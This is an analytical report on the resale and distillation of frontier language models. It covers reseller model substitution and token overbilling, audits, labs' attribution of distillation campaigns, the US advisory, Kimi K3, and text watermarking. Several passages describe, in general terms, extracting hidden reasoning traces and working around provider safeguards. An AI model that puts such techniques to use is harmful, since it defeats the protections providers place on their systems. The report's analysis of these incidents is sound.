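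These tests can also raise false alarms when a reseller uses the model it advertises but adds instructions to each request or changes how randomly the model picks its words. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied such settings on five genuine models. LLMmap raised a false alarm in 19 of 30 trials, and the *Model Equality Testing* method in 29. The CISPA researchers found false-alarm rates of only 3 and 4.67 percent for the same two methods on endpoints they had built themselves. Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which raised no false alarms in their trials, but they tested the kinds of changes that resellers plausibly make.

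*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method meant to distinguish honest changes, such as a different setting, from the use of another model for some requests. A changed setting tends to shift all of the answers, whereas occasionally substituting another model leaves individual answers that look out of place. But a seller who recognises an auditor's questions can send just those to the real model, so passing even a good test doesn't prove that ordinary customers get what they pay for.

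### Later audits, including Claude

The CISPA audit left out Claude, which accounts for much of the resale trade. Fang and colleagues included it. They ask about obscure facts at the edge of what a model knows, and count consistent wrong answers as evidence too. Seven of the 28 endpoints they tested, across six services, failed. Six of the seven were sold as Claude, though two of those were close to the threshold. All six GPT-5.4 endpoints passed. At seven services that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, the cheaper version failed at five and the more expensive one at one.

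Wu and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 at 20 services, using questions that the official models answer correctly and cheaper models tend to miss. Seven of the ten services that charged less than the official price failed for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few services, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The CISPA researchers found no link between price and accuracy, but their comparison covered only three services. The worst result in Wu and colleagues' first round was for Claude Opus 5, with 41 percent of the questions answered correctly through one reseller and all of them through the official API.

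When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, six of the nine services that had failed did so again, three passed, and two others failed for the first time. Some of these changes were small shifts near the threshold, but others were large. A buyer who tests a service once may therefore learn little about what it will deliver next month.

The researchers also checked the bills and found that five services reported at least 4,200 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests, and one reported about 60,000 more. They could compare the bill with the account balance at only one of the five, and there they had paid for the extra tokens. The service might have added hidden instructions to each request or inflated the count.

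BazaarLink Research's industry brief *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) reports a much lower rate of substitution, with signs of it at 10 of 171 endpoints, and at 2 of 149 under a stricter rule that required repeated observations. The audits covered different models and services and used different tests, so averaging their results wouldn't give a rate for the whole market. They are also a poor guide to the cheapest Chinese stations, which have the most reason to cheat. Wu and colleagues, for example, tested only services that had an English interface and accepted credit cards or PayPal.

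### Mislabelled training data and overstated sales

If a reseller diverts a quarter of its requests to other models, a developer that pays for a million Claude answers to train on gets 250,000 from those models, which may be no better than the developer's own. Even the genuine Claude answers may be poor if the reseller has cut the model's reasoning short.

A developer who buys access can test it with its own questions before spending much, but someone who buys logs can't, because the answers already exist and the seller supplies the label. If the logs contain code, the buyer can run it and throw away whatever fails, regardless of which model wrote it. Essays and open-ended advice are much harder to filter. None of these audits examined logs on sale, so they give no estimate of how many are mislabelled.

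Developers with large private contracts may be more likely to get the model they pay for. A company that spends millions has engineers who can test the model, and it can switch suppliers, so the supplier has more reason to deliver the real one. This is a guess, because the academic auditors tested services that anyone could sign up for.

Substitution also means that sales counts, such as the 50,000 Taobao transactions for Claude, probably overstate how much access to frontier models buyers obtained. Subtracting 45.83 percent from the total would not correct this, because the CISPA researchers counted endpoints rather than tokens or customers, and an endpoint that fails a test may still send most of its requests to the real model. A lab's account records avoid this overstatement because they exclude requests sent to another company's model.

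## What the labs' account records show

Unlike outside auditors, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can see how an account pays, where its requests come from and, unless a cloud partner handles the traffic, what the customer asks. In 2026 all three reported that others were collecting their models' answers in bulk, and Anthropic and OpenAI named companies they held responsible. The three labs published totals and descriptions, but very little of the evidence behind them.

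### The accusations of February 2026

On 12 February, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on the CCP a memo accusing DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google disclosed the same month that a single campaign had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts, which CNAS describes as an attempt to extract reasoning traces. Google blamed "commercially motivated" actors without naming any, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. Those prompts therefore shouldn't be counted in a total for Chinese labs, although the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that all three companies had reported attacks by Chinese firms.

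Anthropic gave much more detail on 23 February, when it attributed over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese labs.

MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic says MiniMax was targeting Claude's skill at using software tools and at agentic coding, in which a model plans, runs and corrects its own work over many steps. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of that version's release.

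Moonshot spread more than 3.4 million exchanges over hundreds of accounts of different types. The exchanges covered coding, data analysis, computer vision and software that operates a computer for its user. Later in the campaign, Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

DeepSeek's total was far smaller, at just over 150,000, but its requests look the most like preparation for training. It had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers. It also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which made Claude a reward model (a model whose scores help another model learn from its better attempts). DeepSeek also asked for politically safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks it wanted these to teach its own models to avoid censored topics.

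None of the three labs had replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published. Fortune (2026) mentioned the accusation alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train Claude. The settlement has no bearing on whether Anthropic's account records are right, though it may affect how much sympathy the company deserves.

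### Two counts of the Alibaba campaign

In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*).

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. This period overlaps with the one in the letter, so the two counts can't be added. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter took place in May or later, another 122 million would have followed in the eight weeks after 5 June. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the letter. Anthropic doesn't say whether Alibaba's traffic more than tripled at about the time it complained or whether it later found earlier traffic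 that it had missed.

According to Anthropic, Alibaba collected reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and turned it into supervised fine-tuning data for its own Qwen models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to another pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Alibaba also used Claude for its wider research, including work on training infrastructure and the design of new models.

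### Labs that forwarded their own customers' requests

Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly gave Claude's answers to people who thought they were using a Chinese model. These customers would have paid for a cheaper model and received a more expensive one, the reverse of the substitution that auditors found at resellers.

Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. Moonshot showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. DeepSeek did much the same, but chose customers who reached its models through certain coding tools, such as Claude Code. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own MiMo models, then ran the saved conversations through Claude to produce training data.

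A lab might do this even if it lost money on each request, because the exchanges contain real work, which is also what would make a reseller's logs valuable. If Anthropic is right, at least three labs thought their models could learn something from other people's work that they couldn't learn from invented questions.

The forwarded requests included very sensitive material. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic believes had ties to the Chinese military, wanted help analysing surveillance records that tracked one person on cameras across Chengdu. Requests that DeepSeek forwarded exposed live credentials for a Russian government database. The people who wrote these requests were doing their own jobs, so part of what Anthropic counts as distillation began as ordinary use.

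A customer who had kept Kimi's answers from those ten days could in principle test this claim by comparing them with Claude's, using the methods auditors apply to resellers. However, Anthropic hasn't said which ten days they were.

Anthropic also suspects that Xiaomi offered and then extended a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro to attract developers whose sessions it could reuse. Most of Xiaomi's traffic to Claude began as the trial was ending, which is consistent with that suspicion. But companies offer free trials for many reasons, and Xiaomi may have thought of reusing the sessions only after offering the trial.

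Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, had Claude clean up reasoning traces Zhipu had already collected and grade other models' answers. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu gave hacking exercises to the top model of another American lab, which Anthropic doesn't name, and used Claude mainly to grade the results. Zhipu had first tried Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the data it collected.

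These are Anthropic's counts from the September disclosure, with daily averages worked out from them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
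| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime and MiniMax in September, without giving a count for either. It published no reply from any of the seven companies.

### Purchased logs and a reseller with a hidden owner

The SenseTime case is relevant to whether anyone sells the logs that pass through resellers, which Qian called unverified in May. Anthropic now says that SenseTime trained on transcripts bought from data vendors, and that the vendors' material came from people who reached Claude through intermediaries. It adds that proxy operators often save exchanges without their users' knowledge.

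This is better evidence than rumours among developers, because Anthropic could see some of SenseTime's work. SenseTime used Claude to write the software that prepared its training data, and to launch and monitor training runs. If SenseTime's engineers gave Claude their code and described their data, Anthropic could have read both. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned of the purchases, name a vendor or give a price. The case makes it likely that some logs reach developers, but not that most transfer stations sell them.

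Anthropic says MiniMax went further and set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created the service to collect the exchanges that pass through it. But a company that only wanted to profit from reselling Claude would also have reason to hide its name and leave out its own products.

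### OpenAI's count for July

On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract model reasoning that is hidden from customers. It had seen a little of this activity from 1 July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, then found related prompts from a group of more than 15,000 users. OpenAI says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

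OpenAI's count is far smaller than Anthropic's, but it covers only requests that matched a particular extraction pattern over two days, whereas Anthropic counted every exchange it attributed to a company over weeks or months. OpenAI's figure measures attempts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI gave no success rate and didn't identify the models or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

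OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, but said it didn't know whether a single actor was behind all of it. It cited no technical evidence for the attribution. When Johnson asked for more, the company declined "for security reasons" (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*).

Independent evidence shows that the extraction was possible. In early July, researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models. The attacks stopped working after the providers acknowledged the researchers' report. These tests don't show who exploited the weakness. Anthropic's claim that Moonshot extracted Claude's hidden reasoning in the same months gives OpenAI's attribution some support, but the labs exchange technical indicators, so OpenAI may not have identified Moonshot independently.

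The US government made a related charge in July, accusing Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's model to develop Kimi K3, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture and not from distillation, VOA reported. This explanation of K3's gains could be true even if Moonshot had collected millions of Claude's answers, since the answers may have added little or gone into a different model.

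### How a lab connects an account to a company

A fraudulent account carries a false name, so a lab has to identify its user in other ways. Anthropic described several in February:

- **Internet addresses and infrastructure.** Requests from many accounts may come through the same addresses or servers. This can link the accounts to one another, but if a transfer station runs the servers, they may lead only to the station.
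- **Payment and timing.** DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent matching traffic at coordinated times. One operator was probably managing them, though a reseller's accounts could look much the same.
- **Request metadata.** This is information that accompanies a request, as distinct from the question itself. Anthropic says it led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot.
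- **Corroboration.** Anthropic compared MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

The metadata is the most persuasive of these because it can connect an account to a person, not just a server. But a match with an employee doesn't by itself show that the company ran a campaign, since the employee could have been using Claude for private work. To show that it did, the labs also need evidence from the volume and repetition of the requests.

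MiniMax's quick move to the new Claude model is limited evidence on its own. Programmers who buy Claude through a transfer station also want the latest version on the day it comes out, so a reseller's traffic could shift just as fast. The move is stronger evidence when combined with the match with MiniMax's plans, which ordinary customers would have no reason to follow.

The September disclosure suggests that the labs' requests to Claude were another source of evidence. Alibaba used Claude to help build systems for developing models, and SenseTime used it to monitor training. These requests may well have shown what the data was for, which would explain how Anthropic could name three versions of Qwen that Alibaba trained on the data. Anthropic doesn't confirm that it learned this from the requests.

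Outsiders can't check any of these attributions, because they have no sample of the requests and no estimate of how often the methods identify the wrong company. Anthropic uses the phrase "high confidence" but has published no threshold for it. In the same disclosure, it lists internet domains and server addresses from other operations, such as a network of fake dating apps, so that other investigators can look for them, but it lists none for the distillation campaigns. Publishing such details might help the operators hide, but an independent reviewer could examine the records confidentially.

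### What the US agencies added

The American government has endorsed and extended the labs' account. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). Anthropic has not named StepFun. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

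Parts of the advisory match Anthropic's account. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies say that by mid-2026 Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning. Anthropic describes a campaign by Zhipu against Opus 4.8 in June. However, Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so both accounts may rest on the same evidence.

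Some details are hard to accept as written. The agencies list American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 would still fall outside the period they give. They also say that Moonshot distilled GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that requires no OpenAI account.

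The agencies also say Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September disclosure doesn't support this. It says Moonshot's traffic went mostly to Opus, and mentions attempts on Fable only by Zhipu. The agencies may have other sources, but they don't cite any.

The agencies' broadest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale shows how much effort the companies made rather than how much their models gained.

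### Why one account can look ordinary

The published counts help explain why labs find these campaigns hard to spot. In the Alibaba letter, 28.8 million exchanges divided among 25,000 accounts is about 1,150 each, or 26 a day over 45 days. A student revising for an exam could send as many. The other cases vary widely:

| Case | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
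| Alibaba, June letter | 28.8 million | Nearly 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 1 | Up to about 850 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Zhipu, cleaning reasoning traces | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| OpenAI's July campaign, two busiest days | 16,000 | More than 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

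(The Zhipu row assumes that all of those exchanges went through the 273 accounts.)

Moonshot's accounts would have looked like those of occasional users. A programmer can also generate hundreds of exchanges in a day, because coding software may send a new request at every step, but Alibaba's thousands of accounts would have been conspicuous at least on its busiest day, when they averaged 850 each. The low average in the June letter may understate daily use, because it is calculated as if every account were active for all 45 days. Anthropic was banning accounts during that period, and operators were replacing them. If a typical account lasted a week, it would have sent about 165 exchanges a day.

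### What the exchange counts include

Ordinary use by a lab's staff could account for a large number of exchanges. If 100 engineers each made 50 requests a day while writing code, they would reach 150,000 in 30 days, the total that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. If 300 engineers each made 200 requests a day on 250 working days, they would reach 15 million, more than MiniMax's total. These staff numbers are invented, but the agencies say that MiniMax used Claude for internal software development. The number of exchanges therefore can't establish distillation, and for DeepSeek's early campaign the evidence is almost entirely the content of the requests.

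Anthropic's September disclosure confirms that the company groups different activities under one heading. The cases for which it gives figures on the "scale of distillation attacks" include Moonshot's customers doing their own work, Alibaba's engineers building infrastructure and Zhipu grading another model's answers. Some of this activity still contributes to training. A lab that uses Claude to grade its model's attempts benefits from Claude's judgement even if it never copies Claude's text. Help with infrastructure isn't distillation, though it may be just as useful to a rival.

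Forwarded customer requests are probably a small part of Moonshot's total. At the rate of the ten-day period, Moonshot would have forwarded about 2.8 million in three months, or 12 percent of the 23 million. Zhipu's figures are harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't explain how two of them relate. It counted 770,609 exchanges passing through Zhipu's tool for cleaning reasoning traces, and also attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days, most of them for cleaning.

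Anthropic's figures may also include the resellers' other customers. If the 24,000 accounts in the February disclosure include the network of more than 20,000 that mixed distillation with unrelated requests, most of them also served people with no connection to DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. Anthropic's count of exchanges could still be sound if it sorted the traffic request by request, but the count is too high if it assigned whole accounts to a lab. It hasn't said which method it used. The pool that Alibaba shared with DeepSeek and Xiaomi raises the same problem.

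The counts could also be too low, because they cover only what the labs detected and may miss traffic that went through cloud partners such as Amazon.

### From exchanges to tokens

Exchanges vary greatly in length, so tokens are a better measure of how much text a developer collected. CNAS reports Nathan Lambert's estimate that the February campaigns amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens. That averages about 9,000 to 24,000 tokens for each of the 16.55 million exchanges, or very roughly 7,000 to 18,000 English words. This is long for a conversation but plausible for coding, where a request may include whole files.

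CNAS compares the estimate with the data DeepSeek used for supervised fine-tuning of R1, which the research group Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. Divided equally among the three labs, the extracted tokens come to 50 to 133 billion each, or 8 to 21 times the R1 set. CNAS overstates the difference when it writes that each lab's share would exceed the R1 set "by orders of magnitude". Two orders of magnitude would be 100 times, and even all three campaigns together come to no more than 63 times.

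The labs' shares were also far from equal. Dividing the tokens in proportion to each lab's exchanges gives:

| Lab | Tokens | Compared with R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 118 to 314 billion | 18 to 49 times |
| Moonshot | 31 to 82 billion | 5 to 13 times |
| DeepSeek | 1.4 to 3.6 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |

DeepSeek, the lab that made R1, therefore collected less in this campaign than is in the set CNAS uses for comparison. The table's figures are calculated as if all three labs' exchanges were equally long, which is unlikely. MiniMax's coding sessions probably ran longer than DeepSeek's grading tasks, which would make DeepSeek's share even smaller.

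Developers also collect more tokens than they train on. Coding software often resends the earlier conversation with each new request, so a session of 20 steps may contain the same file 20 times. A developer would remove such repetition, along with failed attempts, before training. The R1 figure describes a finished training set, so comparing it with raw traffic overstates the difference.

CNAS published its comparison in June, before Anthropic's larger counts came out. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July are about 80 times its February total. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long as Lambert's estimate implies, they would contain 1.4 to 3.6 trillion tokens, more than 200 times the R1 set. "Orders of magnitude" would then be accurate for Alibaba, at least for the text that passed through its accounts.

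## What Chinese documents, published datasets and finished models show

A lab's account records don't show whether a developer went on to train on the model's answers. To find out, outsiders have looked at what Chinese researchers write about their methods, the datasets in circulation, and how the finished models behave.

### The Reuters review

Reuters made the broadest search of Chinese records, covering more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and published its findings in November 2026. It concluded that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use in China, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Researchers had American models answer questions, write code and solve hard problems. Companies then built software to automate the process, and specialist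 workers prepared the material for training smaller Chinese models. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive answer and use it many times.

Reuters describes three papers in some detail:

| Date and researchers | American model | What it supplied | Model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Shanghai Jiao Tong University | OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o mini | About 5,000 answers from o1, which GPT-4o mini translated to help make 10,750 bilingual examples | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B |
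| April 2025, Alibaba | OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Training material in languages other than Chinese, which the researchers refined and scored | Smaller Qwen models |
| February 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Plans for coordinating AI agents on programming problems | A smaller model |

These papers are good evidence of training, because the researchers are describing their own work. Alibaba's staff trained Qwen models on answers from GPT-4. But they trained small models to handle more languages, a different skill from the coding and reasoning that the labs worry about most. The quantities can also be tiny. The first paper used 10,750 examples, about one for every 14,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. None of the three papers involves Claude.

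Reuters doesn't say what share of the documents came from leading AI developers rather than universities and manufacturers, so the total of 300 doesn't measure how much China's best models depend on American ones. The categories also overlap. Meituan is a food-delivery company, but its LongCat-2.0 was tied as China's largest model until July (Chen, 2026, *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model*).

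Published papers are a skewed sample, because academics normally have to describe where their data came from, whereas a company writing about its flagship model has good reason to leave out a source that its supplier forbids it to use. Reuters doesn't explain how the researchers reached OpenAI's models. They could have used a transfer station, a colleague abroad or an eligible account on Microsoft's cloud.

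The government documents encourage distillation but don't tell companies to distil American models. In January, for example, eight agencies published a manufacturing policy package that supports distillation for industrial uses. A factory could follow that policy by distilling a Chinese model into a smaller one that runs on its own machines.

One source told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection for training begins. Developers who were collecting answers would want to know this, but so would a cautious company whose engineers use Claude only to write code.

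### What Chinese researchers and engineers say

CNAS argues that Chinese AI engineers and researchers regard distillation as essential to their progress, but it cites only two people, which is thin evidence for a claim about a whole industry. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts." CNAS takes him to mean distillation, though the quoted sentence doesn't mention it. CNAS paraphrases the second person, former ByteDance engineer Zhang Chi, saying that he "appeared" to confirm in an interview that distillation was widespread. Neither Anthropic nor the US agencies have named ByteDance among the companies they accuse.

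The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers, who had trained a model on o1's answers, warned more explicitly that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for stronger labs to make breakthroughs.

People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously.

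Alex Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, met three of Moonshot's senior researchers in Beijing in April, three months before the dispute over Kimi K3. In *Moonshot, Revisited*, he writes that they said they were short of training data, but he did not learn how they dealt with the shortage. They also thought they were "unlikely" to catch up with the American labs, because they had too little computing power. One of them said the team had switched to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after releasing Kimi K2. The tool also works with other models, but if the team ran it on Claude, some of Moonshot's traffic to Anthropic was probably ordinary programming. Colville warns against concluding much from a one-hour meeting with a company on a "charm offensive".

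### Moonshot's explanation of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July 2026. On 22 July, White House officials accused the company of building it by distilling Claude Fable 5.

Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models. In an interview reported in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), he credited original changes to the architecture and named three techniques. The first is a training method that he said gets as much from 20 trillion tokens of data as would otherwise take 40 trillion. The second lets the model handle long inputs more efficiently. The third changes how information passes between the model's layers, which Huang said makes a model of this size stable to train and 25 percent more efficient to run.

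Moonshot has published K3's parameters and a technical report, so outsiders can check the design. The independent researcher Sebastian Raschka did so the day after their release. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026), he calls K3 "essentially a scaled-up production version" of Kimi Linear, an earlier Moonshot model. This supports Huang's claim that the design is Moonshot's own work.

But a good architecture doesn't rule out distillation. Architecture affects how much a model learns from its data, and distillation is one way to get data. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation mainly affect post-training, the later stage in which developers refine how a model does particular tasks. Moonshot could have gained a great deal from its architecture in the long first stage of training and still have used Claude's answers during post-training.

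Li reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked Moonshot's decision to release K3's parameters but conceded that distillation couldn't have produced the model's performance.

Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically to the White House that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July (quoted in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). His dates leave out an earlier release. According to Chen, the US government had withdrawn Fable about a month before K3 appeared, so some people must have had access by mid-June. A few extra weeks would still be far too short to build K3 from Fable's answers, though perhaps long enough for a final round of fine-tuning.

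Xian's argument also doesn't apply to older Claude models, and according to Anthropic's records, Moonshot mostly used Opus. The strongest version of the White House's charge is therefore probably wrong, but a weaker version, that Moonshot trained K3 partly on older Claude models, is still plausible.

China's Ministry of Commerce went further than Moonshot. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), it denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models at all, according to CSET, the Georgetown research centre that translated the statement. That denial is hard to reconcile with Alibaba's 2025 paper. The ministry also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries.

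### Datasets that anyone can download

Developers can train on Claude's answers without an account or a reseller by using published datasets, such as those of Claude's reasoning that Qian found on Hugging Face. Colville writes that by July people were openly offering datasets there as outputs from Fable 5 and marketing them for distillation.

Anthropic could at most identify the person who first collected the answers, because everyone else downloads them as a file. They can filter the file, merge it with others and publish the result under a new name, and after a few rounds of this nobody may know which model wrote what. The original labels may also be wrong. For example, a file labelled as Claude's full reasoning may contain only the summaries that customers see, or the work of a cheaper model.

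Neither Qian nor Colville estimates how many of these datasets exist or how often people download them. A company that can collect 151 million exchanges of its own choosing probably has little use for these datasets. They may matter more to a university or a small company, because a few thousand good examples can be enough to improve an existing model.

Claude's answers can also spread through other models. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has trained on an American model, others can distil the Chinese model. If that model is open-weight, no lab can ban other developers from using it. American developers can distil it too. If Kimi K2.5 learned from Claude, Thinking Machines' Inkling may have inherited some of Claude's habits through data that K2.5 reportedly helped generate.

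### Training data that Chinese labs buy lawfully

Chinese labs also buy training data from American companies, which is another possible explanation for their progress. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites reporting that China's top six labs together spend over $500 million a year with American data companies. Almost no American law restricts these sales. Dagher wants to restrict them, so he has a reason to stress their importance.

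Much of what these companies sell is training environments rather than text to imitate. A training environment is a simulated workplace in which a model attempts tasks and software checks the results. The American company Mercor recently had 256 professionals build a set of these for testing models. They had nearly 13 years' experience on average, and each spent five to ten days creating imaginary firms with their own files and software. Dagher cites an Epoch AI estimate that a detailed copy of an office messaging program costs about $300,000. At that price, $500 million would buy more than 1,600 copies, though the labs also buy other kinds of data.

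The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in January that another American company, Surge AI, sells environments to Moonshot and Zhipu, and that this access "played a huge part" in improving their models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Anthropic accuses both labs of distilling Claude. If one of their models gets better at using software, the improvement alone doesn't show whether it came from Claude's answers, Surge's environments or the lab's own research.

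A Chinese lab that can buy expert data in America doesn't need a domestic supplier. These sales therefore weaken CNAS's suggestion that Chinese labs may depend on distillation because China has so few companies that produce such data. Purchased data and distillation may well complement each other, since a lab could buy an environment and use Claude to grade its model's attempts.

Purchased data may contain American models' answers. Dagher writes that data companies now use frontier models to generate material and judge results, and that Mercor spends more on tokens than on staff. A Chinese lab could therefore pick up traces of Claude or GPT from a supplier without collecting any answers itself.

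### Why a model might call itself Claude

After K3's release, users posted screenshots of it identifying itself as Claude. A model learns its name from training examples, so one trained on many answers beginning "I'm Claude" may give the same reply. According to Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?*, Nathan Lambert considers this typical of distillation, which he thinks mostly transfers a model's style rather than its most advanced abilities.

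The name a model gives itself is weak evidence of whether it was trained on Claude's outputs. A model that calls itself Claude may have learned the name from conversations that people posted online, and a screenshot of it doing so may omit earlier instructions to use that name. A model that gives its correct name may still have learned from Claude, because a careful developer can delete every example that mentions Claude and train on the rest.

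Colville reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested K3 and concluded that Moonshot had trained it on data from an older Claude model but not from frontier models such as Fable 5. This conclusion agrees with Anthropic's records and is more specific than the screenshots, but Colville doesn't describe how Greenblatt tested the model.

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* notes that K3 comes close to the best American models on popular benchmarks but lags far behind in cybersecurity and mathematics, and suggests that both gaps could be signs of distillation. The gaps could also reflect Moonshot's focus on work such as coding, finance and law. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judges the model "somewhat distilled" and probably about six months behind the frontier. He thinks its post-training is closer to the American labs' than its pre-training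 is, as one would expect if distillation helped mainly with post-training.

### How to compare two models' answers

A more systematic test measures how often two models give the same answer. Shared mistakes and arbitrary choices, such as the name of a character in a story, are more revealing than shared correct answers, which are of little use because good models agree on them anyway.

Suppose an examiner asks Claude and a suspect model 2,000 questions with no right answer, and they give the same answer to 45 percent of them (all the numbers here are invented). The examiner also needs to know how often Claude agrees with models that have no connection to it. If ten older models agree with Claude 30 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the suspect is five standard deviations above that average, which looks like strong evidence of distillation.

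But Claude's answers have since spread across the web in articles, public code and posted conversations, and any developer that gathers fresh web pages will train on some of them. Suppose ten recent models from developers that never deliberately collected Claude's answers agree with it 40 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The suspect's 45 percent is then only 1.25 standard deviations above their average, which is unremarkable. The examiner therefore needs recent models for comparison, but models that certainly haven't learned from Claude indirectly are increasingly hard to find.

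Even a clear result would show only that Claude's answers had reached the model, not how. The developer could have used fraudulent accounts, bought logs, downloaded a dataset or distilled another company's model.

### Watermarks and the Treasury Secretary's claim

On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government was finding "watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese ones, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model ‘Theft’*.

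A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In one common design, a secret key is used to sort the possible next tokens into two equal groups, green and red. The groups change at every step, depending on the preceding tokens. The model is adjusted to pick green tokens slightly more often. Readers don't see the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens, which make up about half of ordinary text and noticeably more of watermarked text.

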